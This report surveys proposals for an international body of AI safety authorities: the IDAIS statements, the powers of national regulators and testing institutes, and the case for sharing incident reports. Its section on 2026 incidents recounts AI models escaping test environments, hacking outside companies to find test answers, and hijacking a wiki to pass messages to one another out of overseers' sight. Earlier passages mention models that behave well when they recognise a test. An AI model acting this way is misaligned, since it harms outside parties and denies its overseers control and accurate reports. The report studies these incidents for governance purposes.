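# Proposals for an international body of AI safety authorities

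## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

An international body of AI safety authorities is a proposed permanent organisation in which the national bodies that oversee advanced AI would meet, align their rules, share accident reports and check one another's work. An AI safety authority here means any public body that tests, supervises or regulates advanced AI, whether or not it can compel companies to act. The closest equivalent so far is a looser network of government testing institutes, launched in November 2024.

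The plainest version of the proposal comes from Venice. In September 2024 the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, ended with a joint text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Its signatories wrote that "we need an international body to bring together AI safety authorities". There the authorities would talk, work together on safety rules, and audit the rules of different jurisdictions. (A jurisdiction is a territory with its own rules and regulator: a country, the European Union, a US state.)

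About thirty people signed, but no governments did. Three of the signatories had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing: Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both work in Canada, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Former Irish president Mary Robinson and former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying also signed. The list on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, includes people who work at AI companies, such as Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI. It also includes two officials from Singapore whose agencies would be candidates for membership: Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs the country's AI Safety Institute, and Ong Chen Hui of its Infocomm Media Development Authority.

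The authorities would begin by sharing information and helping one another write rules. The signatories then wanted the body to ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures: registration, disclosure and tripwires. Registration means, roughly, that a developer tells its authority that a model exists or that it is about to train one. Disclosure means handing over what the developer knows about the model, such as test results and weaknesses. A tripwire is a capability or event, agreed in advance, that obliges a developer or state to take set measures. For example, if a model under test managed to copy itself to an outside computer, the developer might have to stop training and call the authority. Later, the body could set standards for verifying safety claims made by developers or other states. The signatories had in mind independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail, and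 mechanisms on AI chips.

Under the proposal, the body would "ensure" that states adopt the measures, but the signatories gave it no inspectors, fines or courts. They suggested instead that states could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. Enforcement would therefore depend on the members, and if the larger ones declined to close their markets, the body could do little more than try to persuade states to comply.

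The body would also audit states' safety regulation, rather than the conduct of companies. The version of the statement in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the magazine Noema, says "eventual auditing", while the archived text says only "auditing". With "eventual", states would open their regulators to outside scrutiny once the body had matured. Without it, they might have to do so from the start, which is a lot to ask of new members.

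### One model, three countries

Authorities would need one another because a single AI incident can involve several countries. For example, a company might train a model in one country and run it in a rented data centre in another, and criminals in a third might use it to break into the computers of a local hospital.

The authority in the hospital's country learns of the harm first but can do the least about it, because the company and the servers are outside its jurisdiction. The authority in the country hosting the servers can order the data centre to preserve its logs or switch the model off, but the company may rent servers elsewhere. Only the authority in the country where the model was trained can make the developer hand over its test results and repair its safeguards, and it may not have heard about the hospital. Meanwhile, the same model is available to criminals in a dozen other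 countries whose authorities would like a warning. Each authority has only some of the information, and they won't share it unless somebody has settled beforehand who calls whom and what they may pass on.

The harm does not have to involve a criminal. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that several AI models got out of badly secured test environments in 2026 and compromised outside systems.

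The example also shows what the Venice signatories meant by calling AI safety a global public good. Economists use the term for a benefit that reaches everyone, whoever pays for it. If the country training the model spends money and political capital on making it hard to misuse, hospitals everywhere gain, so every government has some reason to wait for another to do it. A literature on the idea has since developed, beginning with *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Western and Chinese researchers.

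The model in the hospital case counts as frontier AI if it is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time, or a system built on one. As newer models improve, an older one can drop out of this category within a year or two without changing. A program that only reads X-rays is not frontier AI, even if it reads them very well.

A regulation is a rule that a public authority can enforce. For example, the country where a model is trained might fine a company for failing to register it. A technical standard describes in detail how to do or measure something, such as how engineers should cut a model off from outside networks while they test its hacking skills. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

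The word "audit" covers two different exercises. In a developer audit, independent experts examine an AI company's models, safeguards and procedures. The Venice signatories wanted these auditors to have enough access to staff, systems and records to verify the developer's claims. In the hospital case, the auditors would have tried before release to prompt the model to break into a network. A peer review of authorities examines the regulator instead. Officials from the hosting country and elsewhere would visit the training country's authority and ask whether its rules are adequate, whether anyone there read the auditors' report, and whether the office had the power to stop the release.

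Harmonisation means making the rules of different jurisdictions the same, or close enough that one set of practices satisfies all of them. Suppose the country where a company trains its model requires it to report a break-in within three days, and the country where it hosts the model requires a report within thirty days on a different form. Harmonisation would leave the company with one deadline and one form. In July 2026, the UN Secretary-General called for something similar when he urged governments to adopt common approaches to testing and risk management (UN News, 2026).

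Under mutual recognition, countries can keep different rules, and each authority accepts the other's results. The hosting country lets the model run on its servers because the training country's auditors have passed it. The Venice signatories expected national safety requirements to vary and asked states to work towards mutual recognition of them. A Chinese plan of July 2025 also proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Mutual recognition avoids duplicate tests, but it makes the hosting country depend on the competence of an authority it does not control, which is a good reason to combine it with peer review.

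### From Oxford to Shanghai

The Venice text was the third of four, and the proposal for the body developed gradually across them. The first dialogue took place near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its participants asked for little more at the international level than an "international coordination process". Most of their recommendations in IDAIS (2023) were domestic. They wanted each government to require registration of models above a capability threshold, subject frontier developers to third-party audits of their information security and model safety, and keep the ability to shut down a model and all its copies if it crossed a red line. They left the list of red lines for later.

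The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, supplied one. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the scientists wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
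- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about any of the above.

More important for the history of the body, the signatories at Beijing added an audit of countries to the audit of companies proposed at Oxford. They said regulators should adopt "globally aligned requirements", and that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's regulations passed an international audit. They also wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms. They did not specify who would carry out the audit or which institution would receive the result.

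The Venice meeting was an attempt to fill that gap. It focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The participants proposed that domestic authorities do most of the work. A developer would have to convince its own authority, with a detailed argument known as a safety case, that a powerful model would not cross a red line. The new international body would then bring the authorities together and ensure that they all met the minimum standard. This proposal is more specific than the Beijing one about who does what, but it is also milder, since it keeps market access only as an example of an incentive the members might use.

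The group took a more urgent tone when it met again in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI observed that earlier statements had treated the worst risks as largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety controls. They again wanted an international body, this time to coordinate standards and verification for red lines that outsiders could check. They emphasised checking because they were worried about deception. If a model can behave well because it recognises a test, a developer's clean test report is weaker evidence that the model is safe, including for foreign authorities that rely on the report.

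Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu and one of the IDAIS convenors, said after Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the four statements as a reference in writing policy. As a convenor he is not a neutral judge, and he named no particular rule. The Chinese plan of July 2025 overlaps with the Venice text on testing, emergency response and sharing information about threats. But Concordia AI pointed out that the plan was issued in the name of a conference rather than the central government, and that it identified no agency to carry it out. Gardels, whose institute hosted the Venice meeting, likened the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards and helped prepare several arms control treaties. IDAIS uses a similar method but has not yet contributed to a treaty.

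The latest call from scientists is narrower and concerns AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Around 400 researchers from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, made it in an open letter published on 13 October 2026. They asked for an international body to set containment standards, or rules for sealing such systems off from outside networks, and to keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A month earlier, six American companies had signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement.

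Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to Reuters, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. He may be right about the cause, but his argument weakens the case for the Beijing red lines more than the case for this letter. A registry of engineering failures is useful because engineers in one country can learn from a botched test in another without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction.

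### A forum, and what people mistake it for

The Venice signatories essentially described a forum of regulators. Its members would be authorities that already have duties at home. They would meet regularly, agree on common practice and apply it under their own laws, and each would keep its existing powers. In the hospital case, the forum would give the hospital's authority a named contact in the training country, a form that both sides understand, and some assurance of a reply.

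News reports often mention such a forum alongside other kinds of bodies. One is the scientific panel, which only assesses evidence. The leading example is the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the experts who advise its chair. The chair, Bengio (2026), states at the outset that the report endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach. A panel could tell the hospital's government how good current models are at hacking, but it could not obtain the developer's test results.

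Summits carry political weight but provide little continuity, because ministers gather for a few days, sign a declaration and leave. The UN's dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026 followed six months of consultations and drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. That consultation was wide, but it leaves nobody on duty when a hospital's computers go down. Still, the Venice signatories credited two summits with prompting states to set up AI safety institutes, the government technical bodies that test and study advanced AI, usually without power to make or enforce rules.

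An inspectorate with powers of its own would be a much bigger step. Its staff could enter the company's premises and examine the model themselves, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors enter nuclear sites under agreements with the states concerned. The Beijing text, with its enforcement mechanisms, leans toward this model, as do parts of the Venice text, especially where the body would enforce safety requirements inside member states. The Venice signatories seem to have seen their proposal as an intermediate step, since they called the body an "initial coordination mechanism" and expected states to go further in the long run.

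The last proposal is a treaty that bans a technology or a use of it. One witness urged a Canadian House of Commons committee to have Canada begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In September 2025, more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts asked for international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Under a strict enough ban, the company in the example could not lawfully have built its model. A forum of regulators would instead try to improve the supervision of companies that continue to build such models.

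A red line and the forum can coexist, and a red line would probably need something like the forum, because someone has to judge whether a given model has crossed it. In the Venice scheme, the authority in the developer's own country makes that judgement first, so it must have the staff, access and legal power to do so.

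## Which AI safety authorities exist, and how do they already work together?

Few countries have an authority with the staff, access and legal power to judge whether a model has crossed a red line. In late 2026 the European Union has strong powers but a small team. Britain has a well-funded institute and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has a small testing centre, but neither body can compel companies to do anything. Most of these offices already meet in the international network of testing institutes (the Network), where they work on improving their tests rather than on regulation.

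### The European regulator

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers that took effect that day: the office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also make a developer withdraw a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the largest fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release.

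The Act does not require a licence, though, so a company can release a model in Europe without asking the office first. The office then has to notice the model, decide that it matters and get access to it in time.

The powers also cover foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. If the hospital in the earlier example were in the EU, the office could demand the test results from the developer and fine it for refusing, without waiting for the country where the developer trained the model.

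The office has started to use these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler found the office very cooperative before August and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

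The EU AI Office's main shortage is staff. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models employs 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. They roughly estimated that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees. The AI Office has other staff outside the unit, but 36 still looks low. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks.

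The office and its outside evaluators also struggled to obtain some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August. A power to demand information is of little use when officials don't know that an incident has happened. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

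### The British and American testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British technology ministry. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests models by agreement with the companies, often before release, but no law requires them to give it access, and it cannot stop a release. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

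That counterpart has had three names in three years. The US Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that regulation had come "under the guise of national security". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

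The centre also relies on agreements with companies. In May 2026 the government signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, however, an executive order put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government then asks developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

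Developers can decline. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out that the order expressly says it creates no licensing or preclearance. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors. The NSA's method is also classified, which creates a problem for foreign authorities. If British testers get a different result on the same model, they cannot work out why unless the United States shows them the method. It may well do so for a close ally,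 but an international body would include countries that are not close allies.

In June 2026, administration officials told the civilian centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing in November. The director appointed in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since.

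The centre's place in government is also unsettled. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be softened to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring it more attention and perhaps more money, and both could be right. The more immediate problem for a foreign authority is working out which officials to contact.

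In June 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for the next administration to dissolve the centre, but the centre would also need powers over companies to act as a regulator.

### Other likely members

Japan, Singapore and Canada have institutes closer to the British model. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a government information technology agency. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on companies' cooperation and carries no fines. Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. A bill to regulate high-impact AI systems died in the Canadian Parliament two months later.

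South Korea has an AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 and does testing, and a regulator, the science ministry. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the ministry investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

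The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, runs the closest thing to a licensing system. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, that includes most chatbots. But the assessments focus on political and other forbidden content, so a model that passes may still be good at hacking into hospital computer systems.

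China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities and research institutes that presented itself to foreign governments in February 2025. It has no regulatory powers. An international body could invite the Association, whose members can discuss tests, or the Cyberspace Administration, whose officials can block a release. The Administration's job also includes censorship, which some democracies might find hard to accept in a fellow safety authority.

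US states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

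The table compares the candidates' powers. Recent staff or budget figures are available for only some of them.

| Authority | Legal basis | Can it demand information? | Can it test before release? | Can it fine a developer or stop a release? | Staff or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, but release needs no approval | Both | 36 people in the model evaluation unit |
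| UK AI Security Institute | No statute; part of a ministry | No | By agreement | No | About $80 million a year |
| US centre (CAISSI) | No statute; part of the Commerce Department | No | By agreement | No | $10 million a year |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | No regulatory statute | No | By agreement | No | |
| South Korea: science ministry and AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act | Yes (ministry) | By agreement (institute) | Small fines and orders to correct violations (ministry) | |
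| Singapore AI Safety Institute | No regulatory statute | No | By agreement | No | |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | No regulatory statute | No | By agreement | No | C$50 million over five years |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Generative AI rules of 2023 | Yes | Yes, through a compulsory assessment | Both | |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | SB 53 | Yes, chiefly incident reports | No | Fines up to $1 million per violation | |
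| New York: office in the financial regulator | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, chiefly incident reports | No | Fines up to $1 million for a first violation | |
| Illinois | SB 315, from January 2027 | Broadly as in New York | | | |

### Who could promise what

If the new body asked its members to hold back any model that failed a shared hacking test, the EU AI Office and the Cyberspace Administration of China could do so. The British institute could promise only to warn the company and inform a minister. The company might well listen, since it invited the testers in, but it would still decide whether to release the model. The American centre would be in the same position and has a smaller budget. California would probably hear about the model only after something had gone wrong.

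Different promises would favor different members. If each member had to run the same test within two weeks of a model's release and explain the result, the British institute would be among the best placed. The EU's 36 evaluators would probably have to skip some models. If members had to pass on every serious incident report, the EU and California could use the reports that developers must file by law, while the British institute would have only what companies chose to send it.

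A single list of duties would either demand too much of the testers or too little of the regulators. If the body required only what every member could deliver, it would do little more than exchange test methods, which the Network already does. It could instead ask each government to send both a regulator and a tester, or let members take on different duties according to their powers. South Korea could already send both, but Britain has no regulator with powers over frontier developers to send alongside its institute.

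The United States would have the most trouble deciding who should attend. The civilian centre has the contacts with international partners but is increasingly directed by White House officials, the NSA director decides which models the government examines, and the states can impose fines. Under the US Constitution, a state needs the consent of Congress for an agreement with a foreign power, so California could not accept binding obligations by itself. It could probably share lessons from its incident reports, since states do sign informal memoranda with foreign governments.

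Governments elsewhere have been quicker to open offices than to set up ways of collecting information those offices could share. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did fairly well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical evaluation and on verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, though the true figure may be somewhat higher because public documents don't cover what officials tell one another in private. A country without a working system for collecting reports has little to share with other countries.

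### The Network and its change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when ten governments and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Officials met in San Francisco on 21 November to launch the Network. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not join the Network separately.

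In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and set out four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common practices for testing, including joint tests;
- shared approaches to interpreting the results;
- help for countries with less capacity to take part.

The members cautiously say that they "plan" to do these things, and they qualify the description of every area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They made no provision for binding decisions, a permanent secretariat or reviews of one another's work. They probably could not have gone much further, since an institute that cannot give orders to a company at home is in no position to accept obligations on its government's behalf.

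The United States chaired the group at first. Britain took on the role of Network Coordinator when members met in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. At the same meeting, the group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported that the Network had dropped the word from its name. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interpreted the change as a move away from institutional safety frameworks and towards rigorous, comparable measurement. The Network was following two of its most important members, the British and American institutes, which had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier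 that year.

The new name probably matters more for what the group might become than for its daily work, because research and testing had been central from the start. Officials who wanted to turn a network of safety institutes into a forum for safety rules could have appealed to its old name, but they would now have to explain why a measurement group should discuss regulation.

### What the members do together

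The Network's San Diego meeting took place alongside NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, and members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In July they met in Seoul alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, another large conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after the Seoul meeting, lists the same ten members as the founding statement. India, which hosted the February summit, is not among them.

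The members' first shared conclusions came out in February 2026. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and check how safeguards perform in different languages. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also reports that they could not agree how flexible a template for test reports should be, and that they left open how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous capabilities. Regulators would need answers to both questions before they could exchange reports routinely.

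By July the members had completed a first best-practice document, written for independent evaluators. It addresses a problem for any system of mutual recognition, which is that two institutes can give the same model the same test and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. In a hacking test, for example, one institute might allow ten attempts at each task with a full set of software tools and report that the model is dangerous, while another might allow one attempt with no tools and report that it is harmless. The document includes guidance on such settings, on scoring, and on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If evaluators follow it, one country's results become much more useful to another.

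Three members published papers on the questions left open in February. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as hacking datasets and methods of defeating safeguards. Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole AI systems in realistic settings, since a model with tools and permissions can do things that the model alone cannot. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

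The Network's members can agree how to measure a model's hacking ability, and they have run joint tests to compare their methods. For a regulator, the central question is what score is too high and what an authority should do when a model reaches it. The members have no mandate to decide that. Each government decides for itself, if at all.

The Network's members also do not examine one another. Its guidance covers the quality of tests but not of a country's regulation. When the American centre stopped publishing its model reports, no procedure required it to explain the decision to the other nine members. Under the Venice proposal, members of the new body would at least have had grounds to ask for an explanation.

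The Network also lacks China, and the American government's stated reasons for taking part make an invitation unlikely. NIST, the parent institute of the American centre, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre participates to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members have been less blunt, but with the United States pursuing that aim, the Network would have to change a good deal before Chinese officials could comfortably join.

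Chinese and Western specialists cooperate outside the Network. Qiao and colleagues wrote their assessment under a Chinese-led programme, with one leader from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and another from the University of Cambridge. China has also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed up to in July 2026, although The Next Web found that the plans had few specifics. Neither gives Chinese and Western safety authorities a working channel of communication. If the criminals in the hospital case had used a Chinese model, Network members would have had no colleague in Beijing to call.

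## Why might separate national regulation fall short?

Supporters of a standing forum argue that AI harms cross borders, that each authority sees only part of the evidence, that authorities may duplicate each other's tests, and that governments may relax their rules to attract or keep AI companies. The first two arguments are easier to judge now than when the scientists met in Venice, because in 2026 AI models broke into real organisations' computers during testing.

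### The break-ins of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers usually test how well it can hack. They turn off some of the safeguards that apply to customers, to see the model's full ability, and try to isolate the test from the internet. Between July and September, four companies confirmed that this isolation had failed.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious incident. Its models were stuck on a hard hacking test, so they exploited an unknown flaw in software on the company's network to reach the internet, then looked for the answers at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to them came only on 19 July. According to an earlier OpenAI post (2026), the models also used accounts on four other services.

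AI models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real systems during testing because a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. The same contractor, Irregular, had built the tests for all three companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which Claude published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta's model altered another company's internal systems. Google's Gemini guessed a password at one company and found login details for two others online. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Google said the model stopped each time it identified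 the target as real.

In another OpenAI case, in the spring, agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

| Incident | Who told whom, and when | When the company went public | What a forum could have changed |
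|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | OpenAI told Hugging Face by 21 July, and the European Commission before going public | 21 July (Hugging Face had reported an attack on 16 July) | Faster warnings to authorities elsewhere |
| Anthropic, three cases, from April | Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July, and the Commission before going public | 30 July | Help in reaching the third victim, which had not yet responded |
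| Anthropic, a fourth case, January | Anthropic told the victims after finding the case in August | September | Nothing before August, because nobody had noticed |
| Meta | Irregular alerted the developers concerned in late July | 5 August | Probably little |
| Google, May | Irregular alerted Google in late July; Google made sure the victims knew | 18 September | Notice to authorities up to seven weeks earlier, if Google had owed one of them a report |
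| OpenAI and the German-language wiki, spring | OpenAI told the Commission, which won't say when | 5 September | An earlier warning to German authorities, if OpenAI had reported it sooner |

Outsiders cannot tell which countries most of the victims were in. Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris, and the wiki points to Germany or a neighbouring country, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI named no countries in their accounts. Even the European Commission seems to have been unsure. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies had first briefed the Commission about three months earlier.

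### Who knew what

The break-ins show that harm can easily cross borders, since anyone in the world could have installed Claude's package. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had warned that a country's regulation might fail to manage AI risks even within its own borders, because accidents and misuse elsewhere would still affect that country.

Governments do not necessarily need a forum to hear about such harm, though. Commission officials told Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that both companies had informed them privately before publishing anything. (The member of the European Parliament who complained of learning from a corporate blog was evidently not on the list.)

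Other governments got less information. On 31 July, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, posted a notice about the OpenAI case, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), which relayed what the company had made public. Thailand may have had nothing at stake, but a country with a small market has little leverage to find out from the company. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has said it is working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world on unintended behaviour by its models. If those conversations are separate, only OpenAI knows what it has told all of them.

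An authority that saw only Anthropic's case would have seen one developer's mishap, while one that also saw the Google and Meta cases would have spotted a problem with a shared contractor. Irregular made the connection itself and alerted the developers within days, probably faster than a forum would have. But this private channel did not include the authorities, and Google kept its case quiet until the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google's explanation, quoted in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), was that "the model acted appropriately". That may be a fair description of the model's behavior, but a regulator would still have wanted to know about the contractor.

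The best chance to prevent some of the damage came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in July did not understand the significance of this behavior. If OpenAI had reported the near miss to an authority, and that authority had warned its counterparts, other developers might have checked their own tests in June. A warning would have been useful, because Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public announcement, stopped its hacking tests the same day and had found three cases by the next day.

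A forum can only pass on what somebody has reported, however, and the developers' home country had no federal law requiring such reports. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. The EU's AI Act also leaves a gap, because it requires serious incidents to be reported only once a model is on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in never was. The evidence therefore supports a forum much more strongly if the authorities it connects have reporting laws at home.

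### Testing the same model again and again

If the EU, Britain, the United States and South Korea each test a model's hacking skills, the developer has to arrange access four times and scarce specialists repeat one another's work. Different rules can also keep products out of a country. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warned that developers might not export to places with inconsistent or unsuitable regulation.

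The break-ins are another reason to avoid repeating tests, because they show that the tests themselves can be dangerous. Each test puts a capable model with weakened safeguards into an environment that somebody has to configure correctly. The British institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to analyse that incident. If authorities divided the tests among a few well-built sites, models would have fewer chances to escape.

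Sharing also carries risks. An error by one contractor, Irregular, exposed several developers that used it, and one flawed test could likewise mislead every authority that relied on it. Some repetition is therefore worthwhile, particularly when the second team uses different methods.

Europe has so far had too little testing. While the Commission was struggling to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI gave it access to a new model. IAPP reported that Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency because the invitation came at short notice. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic did offer the agency access to the model. A forum would help authorities in this position mainly by letting them see results from countries that already have access.

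### A game between two regulators

The pressure to relax rules is harder to observe than a break-in, but a simple game shows how it works. Two countries each choose strict or lax rules for AI developers. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for each government, counting everything it cares about, including safety, jobs and investment. The first number in each cell is country A's.

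| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two countries both regulate AI strictly, both are fairly safe and companies gain nothing by moving from one to the other. If only one is strict, it loses companies to the other and is still exposed to the models they build there.

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. A therefore gets 1 more by being lax in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A were certain that B would stay strict, A would still gain by being lax.

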